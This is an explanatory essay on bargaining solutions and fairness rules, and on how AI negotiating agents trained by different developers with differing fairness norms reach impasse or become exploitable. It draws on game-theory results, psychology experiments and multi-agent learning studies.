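Nash defended his rule by listing four properties that a solution ought to have and proving that only his rule has all of them. Kıbrıs (2008) sets them out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, parties in symmetrical positions must do equally well, and the units of utility must not matter. The fourth property, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is that if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they should still choose it after other agreements become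 unavailable.

The example illustrates the proof. Dividing each party's utility by its value at the Nash point, 0.667 for the first party and 0.577 for the second, moves that point to (1, 1). No possible agreement then has a total utility above 2, so the set of possible agreements lies inside a larger, symmetrical set that contains every pair of utilities with a total of at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto-optimality require (1, 1) as the answer for the larger set. The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so independence requires the same answer there. Converting back to the original units gives x = 0.667.

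The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence, even though the condition sounds harmless. Suppose a new regulation forbids giving the second party more than half of the money. None of the four rules had given it that much, and the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian answers stay the same. But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the first party's share rises from 0.618 to 0.732, because the second party's best possible utility has fallen from 1 to 0.71. It's hard to say whether this is a flaw. The second party has lost only options that it would not have received, but each remaining option now gives it a larger fraction of its best possible utility. The philosophical paper *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against the independence condition, and also against Zeuthen's model of how bargainers concede.

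The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies a different condition, *monotonicity*. Suppose new agreements become possible that leave the first party's best outcome unchanged but let the second party get at least as much as before for any given utility to the first. Monotonicity requires that the second party not end up worse off.

The Nash rule can violate this condition. If the parties can choose only between splitting the money equally, giving it all to the first party, and holding a lottery between the two, the Nash rule selects the equal split. Allowing every other division as well improves the second party's prospects, but the Nash rule then moves to x = 0.667, and the second party's money falls from 0.5 to 0.333. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the same change raises the second party's utility from 0.47, achieved by a lottery, to 0.62.

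No rule for two parties can satisfy both independence and monotonicity while keeping the other three properties. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among rules with those three properties, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. The egalitarian rule satisfies both, and even a stronger form of monotonicity in which new options never hurt anyone, but it requires the parties' utilities to be comparable. Kalai (1977) shows in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* that plausible conditions on the bargaining process imply that the parties must be comparing their utilities.

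The main objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that the outcome depends on each party's best case, which that party will almost never get, so a party can gain by having extreme proposals admitted to the list of possible deals. With more than two parties, the rule can also select an agreement that is not Pareto-optimal.

More troublingly, the Nash rule penalises caution. It would split the sum equally if the second party's utility equalled its money, as the first party's does, but the second party's aversion to risk reduces its share to a third. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, a party does better under the Nash rule when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a prediction about hard bargaining but much less attractive as a standard of fairness, because a poor party usually has more to fear from leaving with nothing. Singh and colleagues treat consistency with the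 Nash solution as a core requirement for a trustworthy negotiating agent, so an agent that met their standard would give less to a more cautious party.

### Threats and the disagreement point

Three of the four rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can do better by making disagreement worse for the other side. Nash's 1950 paper set this problem aside by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without its consent.

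Suppose that if the talks fail, the first party can do damage that reduces the second party's utility by 0.5. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −0.5). The sum to be divided is the same, and the damage never happens if the parties agree. But the first party's share rises from 0.667 to 0.811 under the Nash rule, from 0.618 to 0.866 under the egalitarian rule, and from 0.618 to 0.699 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The utilitarian share stays at 0.75, because that rule uses the disagreement point only to exclude agreements that a party would refuse.

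*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats. In the first stage, each party commits to an action it will carry out if there is no deal, and these actions determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties divide the gains from that point by the Nash rule. Each party chooses its threat with the second stage in mind, so it may threaten something that would also hurt itself. If doing the damage lowered the first party's own payoff by 0.1, its share would still be 0.787.

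The calculation is simpler if both parties value money one for one. The Nash rule then gives the first party

x = (1 + d1 − d2) / 2

Without threats, each party gets half. If the first party can make a threat that would hurt it by 0.1 and the second party by 0.5, the first party gets 0.7. In this setting, a threat helps the side making it whenever it would hurt the other side more. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide when the parties can transfer utility to each other.

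Nash's model depends on the commitment in the first stage. Without it, an opponent might not believe the threat, because once the talks have failed, a party gains nothing by giving up 0.1 to hurt the other. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

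A fairness rule could ignore threats and measure each party's gains from what it would have if the other left it alone, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as being left alone. Suppose the retailer says it will cancel its existing orders unless the manufacturer accepts the volume contract. The manufacturer may see this as a threat, and the retailer as an ordinary decision about where to buy. Both could then apply the same rule correctly and still arrive at different divisions.

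### Who counts as a party

The rules also take the list of parties as given. Suppose the first party consists of two partners who ask to count separately, each with utility equal to its own money. Their combined share rises from 0.667 to 0.8 under the Nash rule (0.4 each), from 0.618 to 0.828 under the egalitarian rule, and from half to two-thirds under equal money. Under the utilitarian rule it stays at 0.75.

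Counting people individually is reasonable if they have separate lives and interests, but less so if a company can increase its influence on the result by sending two agents instead of one. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash rule, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength, then multiply the results. Weights could stop a company from benefiting by sending extra agents, but the parties would then need to agree on the weights. Anyone not counted as a party has a weight of zero, however much the agreement affects them.

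### Goods, needs and contributions

All four rules use only the possible utilities and the disagreement point, a property Kıbrıs calls *welfarism*. Two negotiations that match in both must have the same answer, even if one is about medicine and the other about concert tickets. In the example, the second party might be a poor person for whom the first bit of money matters most, or a rich investor who dislikes risk. If both have the square-root utility function, all four rules give them the same share.

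A division is *envy-free* if no party would rather have another party's share than its own. Each party can check this by comparing the shares using its own values, so the parties don't need a common scale of value. When two parties divide money and both want more of it, only the equal split is envy-free.

The test allows a wider range of divisions when people want different things. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and value them differently. At the start, each prefers the other's belongings to his own. Bill values his own at 12 and Jack's at 22, while Jack values his own at 6 and Bill's at 10. In the trade the Nash rule selects, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then values his own things at 24 and Jack's at 10, while Jack values his own at 11 and Bill's at 5, so neither envies the other.

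Envy-freeness fits common intuitions about dividing an inheritance, where everyone has the same claim. It is less useful when the parties have different roles. The manufacturer could not take over the retailer's side of the supply contract, so it makes little sense to ask whether it would prefer that side. Some sets of goods cannot be divided without envy. If two people want the same painting and neither has money to compensate the other, whoever goes without it will envy the other.

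Unlike envy-freeness, a rule based on *need* takes account of why a party needs a good. If the second party must have 0.6 to avoid bankruptcy, such a rule might give it that amount first and split the remaining 0.4 equally, leaving the first party with 0.2. This prevents the most serious harm, which the rules based on utility may not do. However, the parties have to agree on what counts as a need and how to prove it, and a party that has saved carefully may object to paying for one that has not.

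A rule based on *contribution* divides the gains according to what each party put in. If the first party supplied 80% of the capital, it gets 80% of the gains. This encourages people to invest in joint projects because they can expect a return. The rule works poorly when the project needs everyone, because the entire gain would disappear if any one party left, so each can claim to have contributed all of it. In Nalebuff's negotiation, dividing the $5 million by company size would have given the smaller company about $2,500, although the saving was impossible without it.

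## How disagreement about fairness prevents agreement

Two developers can each try to build a fair agent but choose different fairness rules. Stastny and colleagues argue that this difference is enough to prevent a deal, even if neither agent is selfish or wrong about the facts.

### Two impartial agents and no deal

A rule is *impartial* if swapping the parties' names never changes its score for an outcome. Impartiality settles some bargaining problems. Suppose two players get (3, 2) if both name one option, (2, 3) if both name the other, and nothing if they name different ones. Each prefers a different option, but Stastny and colleagues point out that choosing by a fair coin toss that both can see gives the highest possible total and treats the players equally, so players who use impartial rules have no reason to disagree.

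The supply contract lacks this symmetry, because the volume contract gives the retailer 4 and the manufacturer 1, and no contract gives the manufacturer 4 and the retailer 1. Impartial rules disagree in this case about which contract is fair.

| Outcome | Payoffs (retailer, manufacturer) | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both name the volume contract | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
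| Both name the flexible contract | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss between the two | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| The agents name different contracts | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the highest total payoff, the egalitarian rule chooses the one whose smaller payoff is highest, and the Nash rule chooses the one with the highest product of payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule agrees with the Nash rule here and chooses the coin toss, because the toss gives both firms the same fraction, three-quarters, of their best possible payoffs.

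When a utilitarian agent for the retailer meets an egalitarian agent for the manufacturer, both firms get 0, the worst outcome under either rule. The utilitarian agent could have got a combined payoff of 4 by accepting the flexible contract, and the egalitarian agent could have got a payoff of 1 for the worse-off firm by accepting the volume contract. The agents fail to agree because each developer trained its agent to carry out half of a joint plan that works only if the other side carries out the other half.

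Both firms still get 0 if the agents swap rules. The retailer's agent then uses the egalitarian rule and proposes the flexible contract, while the manufacturer's agent uses the utilitarian rule and proposes the volume contract. Each agent proposes the contract its own principal likes less, but the proposals still don't match.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well such agents can do when they meet repeatedly. Suppose each rule's plan is an equilibrium and each agent has the rule that suits its principal. The manufacturer's agent then plays its part in the flexible plan. Because that plan is an equilibrium, the retailer can't gain by abandoning it, so the retailer averages at most 2. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer can't average more than 1. Each firm therefore gets at most what it would have got from the contract it likes less.

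The agents may do much worse than this. If each agent punishes the other forever for any departure from its own plan, the firms never trade, as with the two incompatible norms for monthly contracts.

### Tests with separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested the argument on small neural networks that learned by trial and error in four games:

- *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* has one obvious cooperative outcome and a temptation to cheat.
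- *The Coin Game* has the same structure on a grid. A red and a blue player get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.
- *The iterated supply game* repeats the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game above. It has two cooperative outcomes and no temptation to cheat.
- *The bargaining Coin Game* has both difficulties. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total, while a rule that also values equality lets the player who gains less take a disagreement coin from time to time.

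The team used two learning algorithms. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, contains no fairness rule. Each agent tries to increase its own payoff but takes into account that the other agent is learning too. If θ1 and θ2 are the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies and V1 and V2 are their expected payoffs, the first agent updates its policy by

θ1 ← θ1 + δ∇₁V1 + δη(∇₂V1)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V2

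where δ and η set the sizes of the steps. The term δ∇₁V1 is the ordinary step towards a higher payoff. The last term measures how a change in θ1 would redirect the other agent's next step, and how much that would matter to the first agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this helps agents learn to cooperate.

The other algorithm, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, does use a fairness rule. It trains a cooperative policy for both players that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that minimises the opponent's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects cheating, then punishes for a while. Stastny and colleagues tried two welfare functions, the total payoff and the total minus a penalty for inequality. If the penalty were β times the gap between the players' payoffs in a single round of the supply game, the volume contract would score 5 − 3β and the flexible contract 4, so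 the flexible contract would score higher if β exceeded 1/3.

After training, the team measured performance in *self-play*, where agents meet the partners they trained with, and in *cross-play*, where they meet agents from separate training runs. Payoffs in different games aren't comparable, and choosing one welfare function to judge them all would have taken sides in the dispute. The team therefore scored each pair by

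score = the largest value, over the welfare functions w in use, of (w achieved − w at disagreement) / (best possible w − w at disagreement)

In the supply game, a pair that always settles on the volume contract scores 5/5 = 1 under the utilitarian rule, and a pair that always settles on the flexible contract scores 4/4 = 1 under the rule that penalises inequality. A pair that never agrees on a contract scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which agent gained, so a pair in which one agent always gives way can also score 1.

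In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play lowered scores slightly when agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the bargaining Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality.

When the players followed different rules, the score was 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. This is probably because the pair fails only when the player who gains less from the cooperation coins is also the one that penalises inequality. That player takes disagreement coins, and its partner counts this as cheating. With the rules reversed, the player who gains less leaves the disagreement coins, which its partner would have let it take, so neither has anything to punish. Mutual generosity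 is harmless in this game, unlike in the supply contract, where two generous agents still name different contracts.

Incompatible conventions can arise by accident. Nobody gave the LOLA agents a fairness rule in the supply game, but some training runs settled on the volume contract and others on the flexible one. Agents from different runs then failed to choose the same contract.

These are early results, which the team presented at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, and the appendix gives several reasons for caution. Tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the total in the supply game sometimes learned the flexible contract instead, and the team discarded them. Discarding them makes sense in a test of what happens when rules differ, but the results then can't be used to estimate how often a developer's choice of rule would determine an agent's behaviour. The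 team also discarded runs of the bargaining Coin Game in which neither LOLA agent learned to pick up coins.

Most of the remaining LOLA agents in that game played in an egalitarian way. The team applied the label "utilitarian" to those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome, and pairing them with the others caused little additional failure. This part of the experiment hardly tests normative disagreement, because the two groups barely disagreed. The team also tuned the training settings for good outcomes in self-play, which may have widened the gap between self-play and cross-play.

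The agents were also much simpler than today's negotiating systems. They could signal only through their moves, whereas a language-model agent can propose a coin toss or ask why the other side wants the flexible contract. But the training method assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and a commercial agent would not know them. The emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues did use language models, but both models wanted the vehicle to get through, so it tested incompatible conventions and not a disagreement about fairness.

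### Stand-offs and mistaken punishment

Agents fail to agree in different ways in the two bargaining games. In the supply game, two tit-for-tat agents each keep naming their own contract, and neither treats the other's choice as cheating. They reach a stand-off because neither has a way to respond to a different fairness rule.

In the bargaining Coin Game, agents punish each other because they mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. A tit-for-tat agent detects cheating by comparing the rewards from the other player's actual move with the rewards from the move it expected based on its own welfare function. An agent that maximises the total reward therefore can't tell whether a partner takes a disagreement coin to reduce inequality or out of greed, so it punishes the partner in both cases. Players can punish by standing still so that nobody can collect a cooperation coin. If both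 do this perfectly, each gets a reward of 0.

Punishment can also start by accident. The tit-for-tat method originally estimated the gains from cheating by simulating many steps of play. Stastny and colleagues found that these estimates varied so much that agents detected cheating where there was none, and replaced them with a simpler comparison of immediate rewards.

A stand-off can end if either agent is willing to change its rule. To avoid mistaken punishment, the agents must also be able to recognise an honest disagreement. Stastny and colleagues propose agents that check whether the other side's conduct fits another acceptable rule before punishing it. This check would catch demands that no impartial rule supports, but it would miss a retailer that adopts the utilitarian rule because it favours the volume contract.

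### Choosing the rule that pays

When several principles of fairness are defensible, people often favour whichever benefits them, apparently without noticing. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. Participants who imagined having worked 10 hours thought they should get $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. Those who imagined having worked 7 hours thought the other person should get $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay.

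*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found a similar bias among people bargaining under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. To test whether such a bias causes impasse, Babcock, Loewenstein and several colleagues used a simulated lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them. Before negotiating, each estimates what a judge awarded and what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

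*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules of the 1995 version. The defendant starts with $10, and each dollar represents $10,000 in the case. The players have six five-minute rounds and submit sealed offers at the end of each. If the offers overlap, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each pays $5,000 in legal fees. If all six rounds fail, the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect and each side has paid $25,000 in fees. The plaintiff then nets $5,560, and the defendant loses $55,560. Both would have done better with any immediate settlement between those figures.

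In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when players learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Some knew from the start, while others learned only after reading the case and making their estimates. If knowing their role distorts how people read evidence, the players who knew from the start should disagree more and settle less often. Babcock and colleagues report that the experiment established that this bias causes impasse. The estimates were probably sincere, because each player earned a bonus for predicting the award to within $5,000.

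The 1997 experiment tested a way to reduce the bias. It used the same case with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Half of the pairs received a note explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The other half served as the control group.

| | Control group | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
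| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages correspond to 9 failures out of 26 pairs and 1 out of 23, so the difference is large but comes from a small sample. In an earlier experiment, merely telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

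Across both groups, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Settling immediately saved a pair $50,000 in legal fees, enough to cover a gap of $41,800, but settling after one failed round saved only $40,000. If the players cared only about their expected money, a pair with the larger gap could therefore have found only in the first round a settlement that appealed to both sides.

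The bias also appears outside student experiments. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania often compare salaries with those in similar districts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found the bias in their negotiations. This evidence is weaker than that from the lawsuit experiments. Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that some other factor could have affected both their answers and the outcome.

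People who represent someone else can also make self-serving judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found this tendency in lawyers and law students acting for a client. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their assigned side still influenced their judgment.

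An AI agent can show the same pattern without this psychology. If a developer rewards an agent for its principal's profits, the agent can learn to cite equality or total welfare, depending on which earns the principal more. The bias can also enter earlier, if the developer knows who the client is when choosing the rule, just as the students knew their roles before they read the case. One advantage of software is that a developer can fix an agent's rule before anyone knows which side it will represent.

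The percentages don't apply to AI systems because they depend on the legal fees, the time limit and the particular accident. Having an agent list the weaknesses in its principal's case would be easy to try, but the students' results don't show that it would change what an AI system demands. It also wouldn't help if a developer had deliberately chosen a convenient rule.

### Equal chances or equal money

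In the lawsuit, the players disagreed about how to interpret complicated facts. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) stud ​ies a much simpler dispute, in which two players divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning a personal prize. The prize is $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they can't agree, neither gets anything.

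An equal split of the tickets gives both players a 50% chance of winning, which is worth an average of $10 to the player with the $20 prize and $2.50 to the other. To equalise the money, the player with the $20 prize must take 20 tickets and the other 80, so that each gets $4 on average. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal, and each is equal by one measure.

Each player either wins a fixed prize or gets nothing, so each player's utility can be scaled to equal their chance of winning. A larger prize changes only the unit of utility, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which are scale-invariant, split the lottery tickets equally whatever the prizes are.

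People followed this recommendation only when they didn't know each other's prizes. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an earlier experiment in which the prizes in one game were $1.25 and $3.75. When players knew only their own prizes, they split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received about 67 tickets on average. Equal money would have required 75, so the average agreement was between equal tickets and equal money. Individual agreements varied widely.

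Roth and Murnighan varied whether neither player, only one or both knew the other's prize. For half of the pairs, it was *common knowledge* who had this information: both players knew who had it, both knew that the other knew this, and so on. As Roth and Schoumaker (1982) summarise the results in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, the division depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, and impasses were more frequent when the players' information was not common knowledge.

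A player who knows that the other player's prize is four times as large can argue for equal money. But if the other player might not know about the difference, it is hard to tell whether a refusal comes from ignorance or from a belief in equal chances. Agents for two firms could face the same problem if each has only partial, private estimates of the other's gains. Disclosing the gains openly to both would remove that uncertainty, but it might also give the side with less to gain a reason to ask for more.

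A shared standard of fairness can prevent impasse even when it contradicts the theory. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs of players sat at a table and divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so both received 40 cents.

That standard seems to depend on convention. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan later expressed the prizes in chips and told each player how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth. The players split the lottery tickets about equally regardless of the difference in chips, although they could have argued about chips just as other players had argued about money. People apparently consider money relevant to fairness, but not chips. An AI agent would have to learn such distinctions, and two developers might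 not teach the same ones.

Past experience can also determine what bargainers insist on. Roth and Schoumaker imagine someone who has bargained many times against opponents secretly instructed to let him have 80% of the money. A new opponent who knows this history would take a serious risk by demanding more than 20%. In their experiment, bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs, and these expectations were self-sustaining. Self-play can give an AI agent equally firm expectations, because its training partner learns the same convention and keeps confirming it. Another developer's agent may have been trained as consistently to expect the other contract.

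## How an agent can respond to a different idea of fairness

An agent that never departs from its own fairness rule loses deals with every agent that follows a different rule just as firmly. If it always gives way instead, it gets those deals but becomes *exploitable*, meaning that others gain by claiming more than it considers fair, so they learn to exaggerate what fairness requires. The proposals for dealing with honest disagreement all try to recover some of the lost deals without rewarding exaggeration.

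### Switching rules

Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different fairness norms depending on what the other agent does. Formally, such a policy contains a function that maps the history of play to a norm from a fixed set, and the agent follows the current norm at every point. The function must return each norm in the set for at least one possible history.

They built one by extending the tit-for-tat algorithm from their experiments. The original, amTFT(w), takes a single welfare function w. The new version, amTFT(W), takes a set W of welfare functions that the agent is willing to act on:

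1. The agent picks one welfare function from W, either at random or in order of preference, and plays its part in the plan that maximises it.
2. If the other agent's moves fit a different welfare function, the agent picks again from W.
3. If the moves look like cheating, the agent punishes, as the original algorithm does.

Because the check for honest disagreement comes first, it prevents mistaken punishment.

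Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer negotiate every month, and both agents accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule, and each picks one with equal probability. Half of the time they name the same contract in the first month. Otherwise they pick again each month until they match, and after that neither has a reason to change. On average they lose one month's trade. They are equally likely to end up with either contract, so from then on the firms average 3 and 1.5, the same as from a coin toss.

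The choice must be random because if each agent always adopted the other's rule after a mismatch, the retailer's agent would switch to the flexible contract just as the manufacturer's agent switched to the volume contract, and they would never agree.

In tests of the supply game, separately trained agents with this algorithm came close to the Pareto frontier. They failed only when their sets had no welfare function in common. Results for the bargaining Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible score, were more uneven:

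| | Second player maximises the total | Second player penalises inequality | Second player accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player accepts both rules** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The disastrous pairing improves from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second player becomes flexible, and to 0.91 if the first player does. The difference probably arises because an agent with a single rule does not check for honest disagreement. A flexible second player may start out on the rule that penalises inequality, and a first player whose only rule is to maximise the total punishes it before it can switch. That would also explain why 0.69 is lower than the 0.82 that two agents reach when both maximise the total. Flexibility makes little difference in the remaining pairings.

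The algorithm is only a demonstration. A person has to write down the set of welfare functions and fix the switching procedure in advance. Stastny and colleagues suggest that later agents might learn to deliberate together about which principles to apply.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

The scores in the table don't show which agent gave way. When a flexible agent meets one that accepts only a single rule, the flexible agent follows that rule. So if the retailer's agent is flexible and the manufacturer's agent accepts only the egalitarian rule, the retailer's agent gets 2 and never 4.

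Stastny and colleagues note that adding rules to an agent's set makes neither side worse off. This is true when the alternative is a stand-off, but not when the other agent is already flexible. The average payoffs in the supply game, leaving aside the first few months, depend on the two designs as follows:

| | Manufacturer's agent accepts both rules | Manufacturer's agent accepts only the egalitarian rule |
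|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's agent accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Retailer's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does better with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. The firms therefore have a bargaining problem over how to design their agents. If they choose without knowing each other's choice, in one equilibrium each firm deploys a rigid agent a third of the time, so one pair in nine has two rigid agents and never trades. Zeuthen's concession rule led to the same odds when both agents were equally willing to risk a breakdown.

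A principal can also bias a flexible agent toward one contract without making it rigid. Suppose the retailer's agent picks the volume contract 90% of the time while the manufacturer's agent still picks each contract half the time. The agents match as quickly as before, but nine out of ten of their agreements are for the volume contract. If the manufacturer responds by biasing its own agent equally in the other direction, the agents match only 18% of the time, and they lose an average of four and a half months of trade before their first deal.

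Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Their limit on payoffs for agents that follow incompatible plans was 2 for the retailer and 1 for the manufacturer. Suppose the retailer's agent tries to beat this limit by accommodating egalitarian agents, so that a manufacturer with such an agent averages 1.5. A manufacturer whose agent would have accepted the volume contract and a payoff of 1 can now get 1.5 by having its agent act like an egalitarian one. The volume plan is then no longer an equilibrium, because the manufacturer can gain by departing from it, and the retailer's agent has become exploitable. The argument holds even if the agents can talk to each other.

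Within this limit, the firms can still do better than a stand-off. They could reach payoffs of 2 and 1 by drawing lots among the volume contract, the flexible contract and no deal, each with probability 1/3. This would waste a third of their opportunities to trade, but neither firm would gain from the other's flexibility.

### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for deals of this wasteful but safe kind. The idea came from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

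In his example, two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The programs can read each other's code, which lets them make binding agreements. Their fallback is to defect throughout, which gives them (8, 8). Cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12).

Suppose the second program will agree only to a plan in which it defects once and the first program always cooperates. The first program then gets 9 and the second gets 14. The first program would gain 1 by accepting, but opponents that can read its code would never again offer it anything better. Yudkowsky concludes that the first program should refuse.

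A harder case arises when the second program sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. (The moves alone can't produce this division, so it would take a side payment of 1.) If the first program accepts, every opponent has a reason to adopt a standard of fairness that gives it 13. If it refuses, both get 8. Yudkowsky proposes that the first program accept something like (10, 11). The second program then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to the equal split, so it hasn't gained from its claim. The second program can accept for a similar reason, because the first gets only 10, less than the 11 it deserved by the second's standard.

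The rule behind this is that an agent should do worse than its fair share only if the other side also does worse than its own. An agent can follow this rule by listing deals in advance, starting with the one it considers fair and making each later deal worse for both sides. In Yudkowsky's example, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the agent gives up 2 units for every unit the other side loses. His compromise uses the same rate. The first program lists (12, 12), (11, 11.5) and (10, 11), the second lists (11, 13), (10.5, 12) and (10, 11), and they settle on (10, 11), the deal that is on both lists.

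A program that exaggerates its fair share reduces its own payoff further. If the second program claims that (10, 14) is fair and lists its concessions at the same rate, the lists meet at (8, 10). The second program's payoff falls from 11 to 10, and the first program's falls to the fallback. Yudkowsky recommends ending the list well before that point if the demands are too far apart.

### The dispute over the penalty

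Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, replied with a simpler proposal in which each program gets what the other considers its fair share. The first program thinks the second deserves 12, and the second thinks the first deserves 11, so the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Armstrong argued that this is the best they can do if neither will let the other have more than it thinks the other deserves. In the supply contract, his rule gives the retailer 2 and the manufacturer 1, which is the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived for agents that cannot be exploited.

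The difference between the proposals shows up when the second program changes its claim:

| Division that the second program calls fair | Yudkowsky's approach | Armstrong's approach |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| 11, 13 | 10, 11 | 11, 12 |
| 10, 14 | 8, 10 | 10, 12 |

Under Armstrong's rule, the second program gets 12 whatever it claims, so it has no reason either to exaggerate or to be moderate. Yet its claim determines what the first program gets. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that look after themselves first and, when indifferent, choose whatever is worst for the other side. Even a slight penalty is enough to keep a pirate honest, but without one it can harm the other side without losing anything. Agents that are slightly spiteful or make small errors in their calculations create the same problem.

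Yudkowsky's own objection concerns a population with a few pushovers, agents that would accept (11, 13) outright. By claiming 13 instead of 12, the second program gains 1 unit from each pushover and, under Yudkowsky's rates, loses 1 unit against everyone else. The claim is worthwhile only if more than half of its opponents are pushovers. Without a penalty, a single pushover makes it worthwhile. Once many agents make such claims, they destroy a great deal of value when they meet each other.

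A milder penalty is a reasonable compromise. If each agent takes only 0.1 units from the other for every unit it gives up, the honest disagreement over (12, 12) and (11, 13) ends at about (10.9, 11.9), only 0.1 less for each program than Armstrong's outcome. But an agent then gains by exaggerating once a tenth of its opponents are exploitable, so the right penalty depends on how common such opponents are. One participant in the discussion thought the penalty could shrink towards zero if agents could verify each other's decision procedures.

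Armstrong also pointed out a weakness in both approaches. The compromise leaves some gains unclaimed, so the agents can negotiate again over those. One might offer to moderate its idea of fairness if the other does the same, and this second negotiation is open to blackmail.

### Refusing at random

Graded concession works only if intermediate deals exist. The supply game has only two contracts. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or refuse but cannot make a counteroffer. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything.

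Suppose the sum is 12 and the responder thinks 6 is fair. If it refuses every offer below 6, it gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that 5 is enough. Yudkowsky later suggested that the responder accept an offer of 5 with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer keeps 7 if the responder accepts, so it averages slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 and would do better to offer 6. The responder averages almost 4.3.

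In general, the responder accepts an offer of x with a probability slightly below

6 / (12 − x)

The responder should accept worse offers less often, so that the proposer gets less on average the more it demands. For example, if they are splitting 12, accepting an offer of 5 with probability 84% leaves the proposer with 5.88 on average, and accepting an offer of 4 with probability 72% leaves it with 5.76. The responder isn't retaliating, and a proposer that honestly has a different idea of fairness still gets most of its deals.

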